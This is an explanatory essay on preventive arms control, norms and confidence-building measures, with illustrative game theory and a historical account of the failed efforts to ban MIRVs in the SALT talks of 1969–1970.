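# Arms control norms and confidence-building measures for new military technologies before deployment

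## What arms control, norms and confidence-building measures are

Arms control is any agreed or reciprocal limit on how states develop, test, produce, deploy or use weapons. The limit can be set by a treaty, or two rivals can each hold back because the other does. Hedley Bull, a founder of the modern theory, defined arms control in 1961 as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Krepon 2012, *Hedley Bull*). Disarmament is narrower and means reducing or abolishing weapons. Larsen (2002) points out in *An Introduction to Arms Control* that arms control can even leave both sides with more of some types of weapon, if the increase makes a crisis less likely to turn into war.

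Most arms control deals with weapons that armed forces already own, whereas preventive arms control deals with a technology or weapon that has not yet entered service. This is attractive because armed forces don't have to give up anything they already have. However, nobody yet knows how the weapon will be useful, so negotiators may guard against the wrong thing. Governments have taken that risk since at least 1899, when delegates at The Hague wrote rules for gas shells and for projectiles dropped from balloons before any army had used either on a large scale.

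A norm is a shared expectation about what states should not do, whether or not it is written into law. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise.

### The security dilemma

States that only want to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. Herz (1950) called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. When no authority stands above separate groups, each gathers power to protect itself, the others feel less safe and do the same, and nobody ever has enough. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid a neighbour's coast or cut off its colonies. When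 Germany built up its own navy before the First World War, the British concluded that the ships were meant for use against Britain. Jervis agrees, but thinks they overlooked how vulnerable their own fleet already made German trade and colonies.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, Britain would "have spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum therefore recommended building. It did not mention that neither side might build, which is the option arms control tries to make available.

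How hard it is to reach mutual restraint depends on what each side wants, which Jervis shows with two games. In both, C means holding back and D means arming, with a state's own choice listed first. In the Stag Hunt, a state's preferences are CC > DC > DD > CD, so it likes mutual restraint best and arms only for fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they are DC > CC > DD > CD, so the state would most like to arm alone. If the two sides play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, arming is the only rational move. If they play it indefinitely, restraint can survive through reciprocity, which in arms control means that each side can answer a breach in kind.

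In both games the worst outcome is CD, holding back while the rival arms, and Jervis thinks fear of this outcome contributes more to the dilemma than anything else. An agreement can therefore help without making the rivals friendlier. Inspections that catch cheating early limit the harm to a state that trusted the wrong partner, and a ban on a potentially decisive weapon reduces what a state can gain by arming alone.

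Rosato (2026) doubts that such adjustments matter much, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Jervis, by contrast, treats its severity as varying with geography, technology and how vulnerable a state feels. Rosato's view gets some support from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a survey of attempts since antiquity, which accepts that arms control is the exception. But states have sometimes agreed to it, even with bitter enemies, which is hard to explain if the pressure to compete never eases.

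### What arms control is for

The three aims usually given for arms control come from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to lower the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of war if it comes. Bull's list was slightly different, according to Larsen, though writers often credit him with the same one. Bull too wanted to stop the drift to war and to free money squandered on armaments, but his third reason was that preparing for war is morally wrong.

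The aims of arms control can conflict. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, observes that the arms control he favoured might cost more than an unrestrained competition, since missiles that can survive a surprise attack are expensive. He also saw that a horrible weapon may be stabilizing, because a bomb that is good for punishing cities but useless against enemy missiles gives nobody a reason to strike first. Someone who cares most about preventing war might therefore tolerate such a bomb, while someone who cares most about limiting the damage would want it eliminated. Altmann (2026), in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, resolves such conflicts by giving priority to avoiding war, as most analysts have.

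Arms control does not require trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust might even get in the way, because it stops both sides from seeing clearly what they have in common. He noted that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. According to Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. The chief example is crisis stability, in which neither side gains much by attacking first, so neither has to fear that the other is about to. But Jervis adds that this argument assumes wars can come from mutual fear. If one state is simply aggressive, its opponents may prefer to keep the aggressor's forces vulnerable, and sound military policy then no longer coincides with arms control.

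States also use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes this aim from two others, disarmament and stability. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain used naval arms control to hold Japan to a ratio of six to their ten. The article argues that successful agreements have often served several of these purposes at once. The pursuit of advantage is especially awkward for new weapons, because when a state proposes banning something it cannot yet build, a state that can build it will see the proposal as an attempt to take away its lead. Bull had warned against expecting clever design to get round this sort of difficulty: "There are no technical means of excluding the political factor."

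### Where limits act in a weapon's life

Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which it applies. Non-proliferation rules restrict access to the underlying technology, bans prohibit states from making or storing the weapon, ceilings limit how many they may own, and rules of war govern use. The scheme below adds testing and adoption as separate stages.

| Stage | What happens | Kind of limit | Example |
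|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists work out the underlying technology | Controls on who gets access to it | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Development | Engineers turn it into a weapon | Ban on developing the weapon | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Testing | They try the weapon out | Test ban | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963, which left only underground nuclear tests |
| Production | Factories build and states stockpile it | Ban, or ceiling on numbers | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, which capped capital ships |
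| Deployment | Units receive it and station it | Ban on placing it somewhere, or a cap on deployed numbers | Outer Space Treaty, 1967, which bars weapons of mass destruction from orbit |
| Adoption | Armed forces build it into doctrine, budgets, training and war plans | Mostly self-restraint that invites a matching response | Schelling's 1960 proposal for forces visibly designed to wait out a crisis |
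| Use | Armed forces fight with it | Ban or restriction on use | Geneva Protocol, 1925, on gas and germ weapons |

Many treaties restrict weapons at several stages. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid states to develop or keep the weapons. A treaty that restricts only a late stage still allows the earlier ones. The Geneva Protocol, for example, forbade states to use gas in war but left them free to make and store it. Restrictions on earlier stages rule out more activity, but they also come closer to the work of civilian laboratories and factories.

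Adoption is the stage that law covers least. Doctrine, the official account of how a military intends to fight, is set out in manuals and taught in staff colleges, and a foreign government has little standing to change it. Schelling thought that negotiating in detail which forces count as stabilising would be extraordinarily difficult, perhaps impossible. He recommended that each side build such forces conspicuously and hope that the other would understand why.

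The stage also affects how complicated a rule can be. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the Cold War missile treaties could be intricate because they had only two parties and governed what those parties built and stationed in peacetime. A rule on use, by contrast, has to hold even when an army is losing a war.

### Treaties, customs and unspoken rules

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. Customary international law develops from what states do over time and come to regard as obligatory. One example is the prohibition on poison in war, which is far older than any modern treaty. A political declaration is a written promise without legal force. In a unilateral moratorium, one state announces that it will stop doing something, usually for as long as others stop too. In tacit restraint, states hold back without announcing it.

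By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had gone for some time without testing nuclear weapons, despite having no signed agreement. Schelling considered this genuine arms control because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He thought signed agreements also last mainly because of this expectation. He conceded that the arrangement was tentative and conditional. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and in 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty made part of the restraint law. The moratorium shows that rivals can stop testing without a treaty, but that such an arrangement can end quickly.

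In the same period, each side also quietly kept its patrolling bombers behind lines that the other could recognise, and neither jammed the other's military communications. Schelling noticed that limits of this type have to be simple. Two governments can both settle on "no nuclear weapons" without talking, but not on a particular size of warhead. A focal point is a line so simple that each rival can expect the other to recognise it. A more complicated limit has to be written down so that both sides observe the same rule.

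Scharre and Lamberth find that legal form has little or no bearing on whether restraint lasts. States broke legal commitments on gas in the First World War and on bombing undefended cities in the Second, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 for controlling exports useful in making chemical and biological weapons, has lasted without legal force. The comparison is not quite fair to treaties, since a promise about exports in peacetime is easier to keep than one about weapons in a world war. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that a declaration is merely a failed treaty.

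On their account, states hold back either because they sense that the act is wrong or because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. These motives are easy to confuse while both sides show restraint. The difference becomes clear when the victim cannot retaliate, as when Bashar al-Assad used gas against Syrians. If a norm restrains only states that fear retaliation, the norm itself adds little to their restraint.

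### How a confidence-building measure differs from a limit

A limit restricts what a state may have or do, while a confidence-building measure (CBM) tells its rivals more about what it has or is doing, or lets them ask it sooner. If two neighbours agree to cap their tank forces, one of them may have to scrap tanks. If they instead agree to announce large exercises in advance, both can keep all their tanks, and each has less reason to mistake an exercise for an invasion.

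Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces modern confidence-building measures (CBMs) to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary measures for exchanging information about major military activities, giving notice of them and letting other states observe them. Later European agreements added verification and on-site inspection. CBMs and limits can overlap. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, which Puscas counts as a CBM, restricted how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other, though not how many ships either country could build.

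CBMs address the part of the security dilemma that comes from states misreading each other. They can help when a state is arming out of mistaken fear, but can do much less when the fear is justified. That is one reason governments argue about what CBMs are for. The United Nations' *Regional disarmament and confidence- and security-building measures* describes it as generally accepted that CBMs should support disarmament without becoming a substitute or a precondition for it. Puscas reports that in talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan has insisted that CBMs complement binding rules and cannot replace them, while the United Kingdom has argued that a binding treaty could not replace CBMs either.

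In practice, limits and CBMs depend on each other. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) records that CBMs tend to lose participants when they stand alone, and that they weaken when states abandon the agreements linked to them.

### What "before deployment" means

Altmann defines preventive arms control as applying to technologies or systems "not (yet) introduced into the armed forces". Taken strictly, the period "before deployment" ends on the day units receive the weapon. But an army can issue a few hundred of a new device years before it rewrites any manual around them, and until then it doesn't depend on them. That dependence may matter more than the delivery date in determining whether restraint is still easy.

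The threshold also differs from state to state. Altmann lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty among agreements with preventive elements, but five states had already tested nuclear weapons by 1968, so the treaty was preventive only for the others. He also lists the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came nearly eighty years after the first large gas attacks and was preventive only for agents that nobody had yet made.

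Deployment may be harder to date for software than for a warship, because software may have no equivalent of a commissioning date. Suppose an air force fields a drone whose operator picks every target, and two years later an update lets the program pick them. The update turns an aircraft already in service into an autonomous weapon system, one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The next update may alter it again. Development, testing and deployment would then happen together, rather than one after another as with an artillery shell.

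The earlier stages are harder to tell apart when militaries buy from civilian firms. If a company has already built and tested an image-recognition program for commercial customers, a ban on development or testing would come too late to affect the military version, unless it had also covered the civilian one. This problem arises with dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian applications, and it is extreme for AI. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and remark that "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas", not least because people disagree about what counts as AI. Much military AI may only do noncombat tasks, such as predicting when an engine needs maintenance.

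They conclude that states would do better to limit particular applications, and that rules for new weapons last longer when they are based on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical details that will change. Their model is the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently. Under this approach, "before deployment" applies to a function, such as letting software choose whom to attack, regardless of which machine or version performs it. An early limit would then have to come before armed forces rely on the function, and outsiders may find that moment much harder to spot than the launch of a ship.

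## Why restraint is harder to agree once armed forces depend on a weapon

An army that gives up a weapon it relies on has to find another way to do the same job and pay for the change. A ban on a new weapon avoids this and, as Scharre and Lamberth add, may come before any officials have become advocates for the weapon. They cite the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate. But dependence builds up in several ways, not all of which begin at deployment. A contractor may lobby for a missile years before any general writes it into a war plan, and both may act before anyone knows whose missile is better.

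### The Collingridge dilemma

The choice between acting early and acting late arises with other technologies too. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called it the dilemma of control in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still change how it develops, but doesn't know enough about the harm it will do to justify interfering. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

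Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harm is obvious and change is difficult. Collingridge attributed this to interdependence, since other technologies have grown up around the car and anyone who wants to change it has to change them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives a more political reason: groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control.

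Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised governments to prefer decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing about the harm cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. He also doubts that anyone is ever that ignorant. Someone in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than someone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Negotiators can often predict some of a new weapon's effects because it resembles older weapons in some respects, though the resemblance can also mislead them.

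A moratorium or a treaty with an expiry date is the closest arms control comes to what Collingridge called a correctable decision. A government unsure of a weapon's value will find either easier to accept than a permanent ban. But its rival can see how easy the commitment is to reverse, and so has less reason to hold back in return. Collingridge was considering how a society controls its own technology, where this problem doesn't arise.

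### How dependence builds up

Armed forces come to depend on a weapon partly because they give up the alternatives. An army that trusts its missiles may disband some of its artillery, and then it needs the missiles more than it did when it bought them. Allies can come to depend on a weapon too. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the American promise to defend West Germany rested in part on nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union. That superiority had lost much of its military use by 1963, when President Kennedy understood that even if the United States struck first, it could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. But it was still needed politically, because Kennedy had told Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that superior forces had won the confrontation over Cuba, and his administration kept promising superiority to its allies and to voters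 at home.

Armed forces can also have a weapon in service without depending on it much. Scharre and Lamberth mention the German sawback bayonet of the First World War, which had a serrated edge for cutting wood and reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it unilaterally after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one. An ordinary bayonet and a separate saw would presumably do just as well. Many states have since given up landmines and cluster munitions they already owned, although the United States, Russia and China, which have large stocks and plans for using them, did not join either of the treaties banning them. Deployment therefore seems to be a rough guide to how hard a weapon would be to replace.

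People whose budgets and careers depend on a weapon have a reason to keep it whether or not the war plans need it. *Technology and the Arms Race* (1990) suggests why governments find these people hard to overrule. Nobody has a usable definition of failure for a country's strategic weapons as a whole, so each part of the organisation uses its own definition of success. A bomber force might count the aircraft it has ready to fly, and a laboratory the warhead designs it has completed. Both can then report success and ask for more money without anybody having shown that the country is safer.

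A government can sometimes buy out the people who make their living from a weapon. In 1592 tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea. After the Tokugawa shogunate took control of Japan in 1603, it moved the gunsmiths to one city and, from 1609, paid them a salary whether they made guns or not. Japan then did almost entirely without firearms for some 250 years. The restriction came well after guns had entered service, yet Scharre and Lamberth count it among the most successful weapons restrictions ever. But the shogunate had just ended the feudal wars in which guns had been useful, and the samurai preferred swords. A government with an armed rival across the border could pay off its contractors and still have a military reason to keep the weapon.

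States also learn from trials and deployment who is ahead. Until then, two governments can each hope to win the race and fear losing it, but afterwards the leader knows what it would lose under a ban. It may still accept a limit that protects its lead. By Cameron's account, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued to the Senate in 1963 that the Partial Test Ban Treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. The Soviet Union signed anyway because the treaty made it much harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, which mattered more to it.

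Even leaders willing to accept limits have to agree on numbers. A ban on a weapon nobody owns can treat every state alike, but a limit on existing forces has to either preserve or change the inequalities between them. This problem recurred at the naval conferences between the world wars. In 1930 the United States and Britain settled a dispute over classes of cruiser that had previously prevented agreement, and the London Naval Treaty then fixed tonnage by ratios between the fleets. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* reports that Japan walked out of the next London conference in 1936. Japan had been assigned the smaller share, and every renewal of the limits reopened the question of whether its share should be smaller.

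The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a similar difficulty because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them. Cameron reports that its drafters had all parties promise to pursue disarmament, though not to conclude it, partly to make the other states' "second-class" status easier to accept. Most states eventually joined because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb either. But India, Pakistan, Brazil, Israel and South Africa had refused to sign when the treaty came into force in 1970, and some of them were among the states best able to build a bomb. South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s, but the other three never have.

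It is less clear that countermeasures make agreement harder. Once a state has built air defences against a rival's bombers, it has its own crews and contractors to satisfy, and the rival may already have improved the bombers in reply. Negotiators then have to deal with two weapons instead of one, as happened with missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles. On the other hand, a good countermeasure makes the original weapon less valuable and limits the damage if the other side cheats. The gas mask did both, although it did not make gas useless because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot badly. An army with masks still risks less by renouncing gas than an army without them. In such a case, agreement might even be easier after a weapon is deployed than before.

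### The veil of uncertainty

A state that doesn't yet know whether it will lead or follow has a selfish reason to want a rule it could accept in either position. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions, and called the condition a veil of uncertainty. The more people a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to work out whether it will favour them, so they look for a rule that protects them if things go badly. Buchanan's standard example, according to Econlib, is the law on liability for accidents. Almost nobody knows whether they will cause an accident or be hurt in one, so people with quite different interests can agree on who should pay.

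The philosopher John Rawls had used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, which asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society. The uncertainty Buchanan describes is real, so it is more useful for explaining what governments do, but it can also disappear, and a successful weapons test may be enough to end it.

The political scientist Oran Young drew on Brennan and Buchanan to apply this kind of reasoning to relations between states. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, proposed a model he called institutional bargaining. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, describe it as states searching for terms that all can accept, with imperfect information about what the possible agreements would be worth to them. The states have to explore what is available rather than haggle over a known sum, and may discover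 terms that leave all of them better off.

Young took his cases from natural resources and the environment, and presumed that agreements on these subjects do not differ fundamentally from others. That seems too strong for weapons. A country that forgoes a decisive weapon while a neighbour cheats may lose a war, which is far worse than losing fish to a neighbour that breaks a fishing agreement. The veil of uncertainty may therefore make an early ban attractive but still leave states too afraid of cheating to sign it. Uncertainty is also not essential to agreement, since Levy and colleagues note that the parties in some negotiations strike a deal even when they have a clear idea of what each option is worth to them.

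### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers can separate the difficulty caused by knowing who is ahead from the difficulty caused by having adopted the weapon. Suppose two states can both develop a new weapon and one will end up in the lead. Compared with neither state having it, the leader gains 4 and the follower loses 6. A ban that both keep is worth 0 to each.

If each state gives itself an even chance of leading, it expects the race to bring it

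0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.

Both prefer the ban, even if neither cares at all what happens to the other.

Now suppose trials have shown who is ahead, but neither side has yet put the weapon into service. A ban would leave the leader 4 worse off, so it would refuse one if it got nothing in return. The follower would gain 6, so it could offer a concession worth 5 on another matter, and each side would end up 1 better off than without a deal.

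Finally, suppose that the leader has adopted the weapon and would have to spend 2 to refit its forces to operate without it. Under a ban, the leader would now lose 4 + 2 = 6. That is at least as much as the follower would gain, so no concession can leave both better off.

| Stage of the race | What a ban is worth to each side | Total gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will lead | 1 to each | 2 |
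| Leader known, weapon not yet in service | −4 to the leader, 6 to the follower | 2 |
| Leader has adopted the weapon | −6 to the leader, 6 to the follower | 0 |

In this example, a ban is enough by itself when nobody knows who will lead. Once the states learn who is ahead, there is still a gain from a ban, but the follower has to give the leader something in return for it. States do make such trades. Cameron describes an implicit one behind the test ban, in which West Germany would have less reason to seek nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone. But the follower must have something the leader wants, and the leader must believe it will receive it.

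The early ban can fail too. Let *p* be the chance that a state gives itself of leading. It expects the race to be worth

4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6,

which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.6. A state that puts its chance of leading above 60% therefore refuses even the early ban, unless someone pays it to accept. If the other state shares its view of the odds, payment is still possible. At 70%, the favourite expects to gain 1 and the other expects to lose 3, so a concession worth 2 would suit both.

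Agreement is harder still if both governments are confident. Suppose each puts its own chance of coming out ahead at 65%. Each then expects to gain 0.5 and refuses the ban, although together they are certain to lose 2. They cannot both be right about the odds, but neither has proof that it is wrong until the trials are over. Concessions do not help, because each thinks the other should make them. Early uncertainty therefore favours agreement only if governments admit that they are uncertain.

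The 60% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. A state refuses restraint when its chance of leading is greater than the follower's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the leader's gain. If the follower lost 16 instead of 6, a state would have to be more than 80% confident of leading before it refused. If the leader's gain also rose to 16, the threshold would fall to 50%. Fear of coming second is therefore not enough to secure agreement if the gain from leading is also large, as it is for a weapon expected to win wars outright.

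Governments have no reliable figure for *p* and will often have to use estimates from their own laboratories and armed services, which may want the programme to go ahead.

### Whether supporters organise before deployment

A weapon probably gains organised supporters before it enters service, so even early talks are unlikely to avoid them. *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, the conclusion to a set of case studies on military research, stresses that concerted research goes into every system and its parts, from metal alloys and fuels to radar. The people who do this work have money and reputations at stake long before the weapon reaches soldiers. That gives them a motive to defend it, though it doesn't show how often they succeed.

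Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) compares how the United States and the Soviet Union developed weapons, with battlefield nuclear weapons as its main case. He argued that new American weapons tended to start with scientists and military officers who saw a technical possibility. They built support for it in the services and in Congress, then found a threat or a mission that would persuade senior leaders to approve it. The more centralised and secretive Soviet system discouraged such initiatives. Soviet leaders usually ordered major programmes themselves, often in response to something the United States had done, and the bureaucracy then mobilised to carry them out.

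If Evangelista is right, the American supporters were in place before the decision to build a weapon, let alone deploy it, while the Soviet ones gained their influence later. The hydrogen bomb fits the American pattern. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to develop it. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were already campaigning for the bomb, with allies in Congress and the Air Force. President Truman sided with them in January 1950, more than two years before the first full test and before anyone had a workable design. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, had strengthened their case, so lobbying alone does not explain his decision. But even at that early stage, an offer to ban the hydrogen bomb would have met organised opposition in Washington.

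This weakens the case for early arms control less than it might seem to. Before deployment, a government can overrule a laboratory that wants a weapon without rewriting a war plan or replacing anything. After deployment, the laboratory has allies among the commanders who use the weapon. These supporters do not always prevent an agreement, but they may demand more concessions in return for accepting one. According to Cameron, American administrations kept modernising their nuclear forces after signing treaties with the Soviet Union, which persuaded some sceptical hawks at home, as well as nervous allies, that the country could still defend its interests. Such a bargain gets the treaty accepted, but some of the competition moves to whatever the treaty does not limit.

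Agreements gain supporters too. Levy and colleagues describe Harald Müller's study of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted the superpowers' missile defences. Powerful agencies in Washington later wanted to pursue strategic defences that would have broken the treaty, and others in Moscow pushed ahead with an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. Müller found that opponents of these plans within both governments gained real leverage by arguing that the plans endangered a treaty worth keeping. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build the defences it prohibited.

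## Talks that began after testing: multiple warheads and anti-satellite weapons

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The same talks failed to stop the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), the most important new offensive weapon of the period. A missile with MIRVs carries several nuclear warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States had first tested one fifteen months before the talks opened. In 1978 the two governments began to discuss a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which the Soviet Union had been testing for ten years, but those talks failed too. Starting so late made agreement harder, but the governments may also never have much wanted a ban.

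### Why multiple warheads reward striking first

A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile in its silo, so an attacker uses at least as many missiles as it destroys. A MIRVed missile has a small steerable stage, called a bus, that releases its warheads one at a time on separate paths. If the warheads are accurate enough, one missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

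Suppose that two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and that a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 800 missiles and has none left, while its victim has about 200. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing 667 missiles. The chance that a silo survives both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the victim has about 40 missiles left and the attacker has 333.

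| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 200 | 40 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 333 |

More generally, if each missile carries *m* warheads and each warhead has a probability *p* of destroying its silo, an attacker that aims one warhead at each silo destroys *m* × *p* missiles for every missile it fires. The victim loses more missiles than the attacker fires only if *m* × *p* is greater than 1. That is impossible with single-warhead missiles but easy for both countries with MIRVs, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first in case the other does.

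This arithmetic leaves out submarines and bombers, many of which would survive to retaliate. It also assumes that the victim's missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, told the Americans in April 1970 that early-warning systems might allow a country to launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, according to *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973). But a country that relied on this would have to launch a nuclear attack within minutes of a warning that could be false.

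American officials denied that their own MIRVs were meant to hit missile silos. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, argued that the United States needed many small, well-separated warheads to be sure that some would get through the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. On this view, American MIRVs made war less likely by protecting the ability to retaliate. However, in other statements, the Pentagon discussed making the new Poseidon submarine missile accurate enough to hit hardened targets, and several witnesses warned that Soviet planners would find this provocative.

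The Soviet SS-9 missile was much larger than the American Minuteman and could carry more and bigger warheads. In June 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that each SS-9 could carry eight MIRVs by 1978, so 400 of them could deliver 3,200 warheads, or more than three for every Minuteman silo.

### Why a test ban could be checked and a deployment ban could not

Testing a MIRV requires flying it, and a rival can use radars and other sensors to track the missile, count the objects that separate from it and measure how far apart they land. One secret flight would not be enough, because armed forces want many successful tests before they rely on a weapon. The United States had flown seven Minuteman tests with MIRVs by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

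Once a missile is in its silo, a cover hides its warheads, so satellite photographs cannot show whether it carries one or three. The House committee concluded that the only sure check was for each side to uncover its warheads for the other to inspect, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse and the United States might refuse too. This created what the committee called a point of no return, when one side had tested MIRVs enough to trust them and the other would have to assume it was deploying them, whatever it promised.

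In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, Spiers (1970) recommended that a ban on MIRV tests also cover manoeuvring warheads and simpler missiles whose several warheads all fall on one target. Otherwise a state might develop part of the technology under another name. Spiers also wanted both sides to announce their permitted missile tests in advance and hold them on agreed ranges.

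Military leaders doubted that even this would work. At a June 1969 meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, an official asked whether the United States would see the final Soviet tests. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the Soviet Union could test the system on a shorter-range missile. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, added that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agency searched, but he thought the agency could probably give timely warning of cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. Kissinger's scientific advisers later concluded that the United States could safely monitor a ban without inspections.

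### From the first test to deployment

The best chance to stop MIRVs may have come in the summer of 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson in June that he was ready to discuss strategic weapons more concretely. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban but avoided saying so because the military would have resisted. The Joint Chiefs approved a negotiating position only after the first American flight test on 16 August, though that position left open the possibility of a ban. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could not begin the talks.

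Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 but did not start the talks until November, and the tests continued in the meantime. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the delegation, proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Nixon forbade him to offer this to the Soviet Union. At the June meeting, however, Nixon asked Wheeler, "Why not stop testing for a year? Would it bother you?" Wheeler said it would, because the American system was not yet satisfactory and the Soviet one might be. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, thought the Soviet Union might be ahead. In fact, it had only tested missiles whose warheads could not be aimed at separate targets, and its first MIRV tests came in 1973.

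The Pentagon opposed a pause in 1969 partly because the United States might be behind, and it still opposed a ban in 1970, when the United States was clearly ahead. This suggests that its position did not depend much on who was ahead. The American programme began in January 1965, and by the time diplomats could discuss it, the armed services had planned their next generation of missiles around it.

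Neither delegation raised MIRVs during the first round in Helsinki. Nixon had told the Americans not to, and Smith suspected that the Soviet side was waiting for American public opinion to force the United States to address the subject. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend new strategic weapons. Two Republicans had drafted it, and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, promised his party's support for any such offer from the president (Congressional Record, 1970). The resolution did not bind Nixon, whose negotiators were due in Vienna a week later.

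Each government then proposed a MIRV ban on terms the other was bound to reject. At the end of the year, a committee of outside advisers chaired by the lawyer John McCloy suggested how to combine the two proposals.

| Proposal | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 1970 | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet Union, April 1970 | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |
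| McCloy's committee, December 1970 | Banned | Banned | Banned | None |

The American proposal would have let the United States keep producing and storing a weapon it had already tested, while barring the Soviet Union from ever testing one. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and Washington would have had no way to check that factories were not making MIRVs. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, blames the failure on Moscow for wanting to limit activities that nobody could verify. Kieninger instead writes that Kissinger demanded inspections and left production out of the proposed ban so that the Soviet Union would refuse, while Congress would see that the administration had asked for a ban.

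The first Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs went into silos in the summer of 1970, although Kieninger dates deployment to 1971 or 1972. McCloy's committee, whose members included Rusk and the future CIA director William Casey, tried once more on 1 December, urging Nixon to offer a standstill in which the United States would hold back its deployment and the Soviet Union would stop flight testing while they negotiated. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" and that its renewed proposal did not seem serious.

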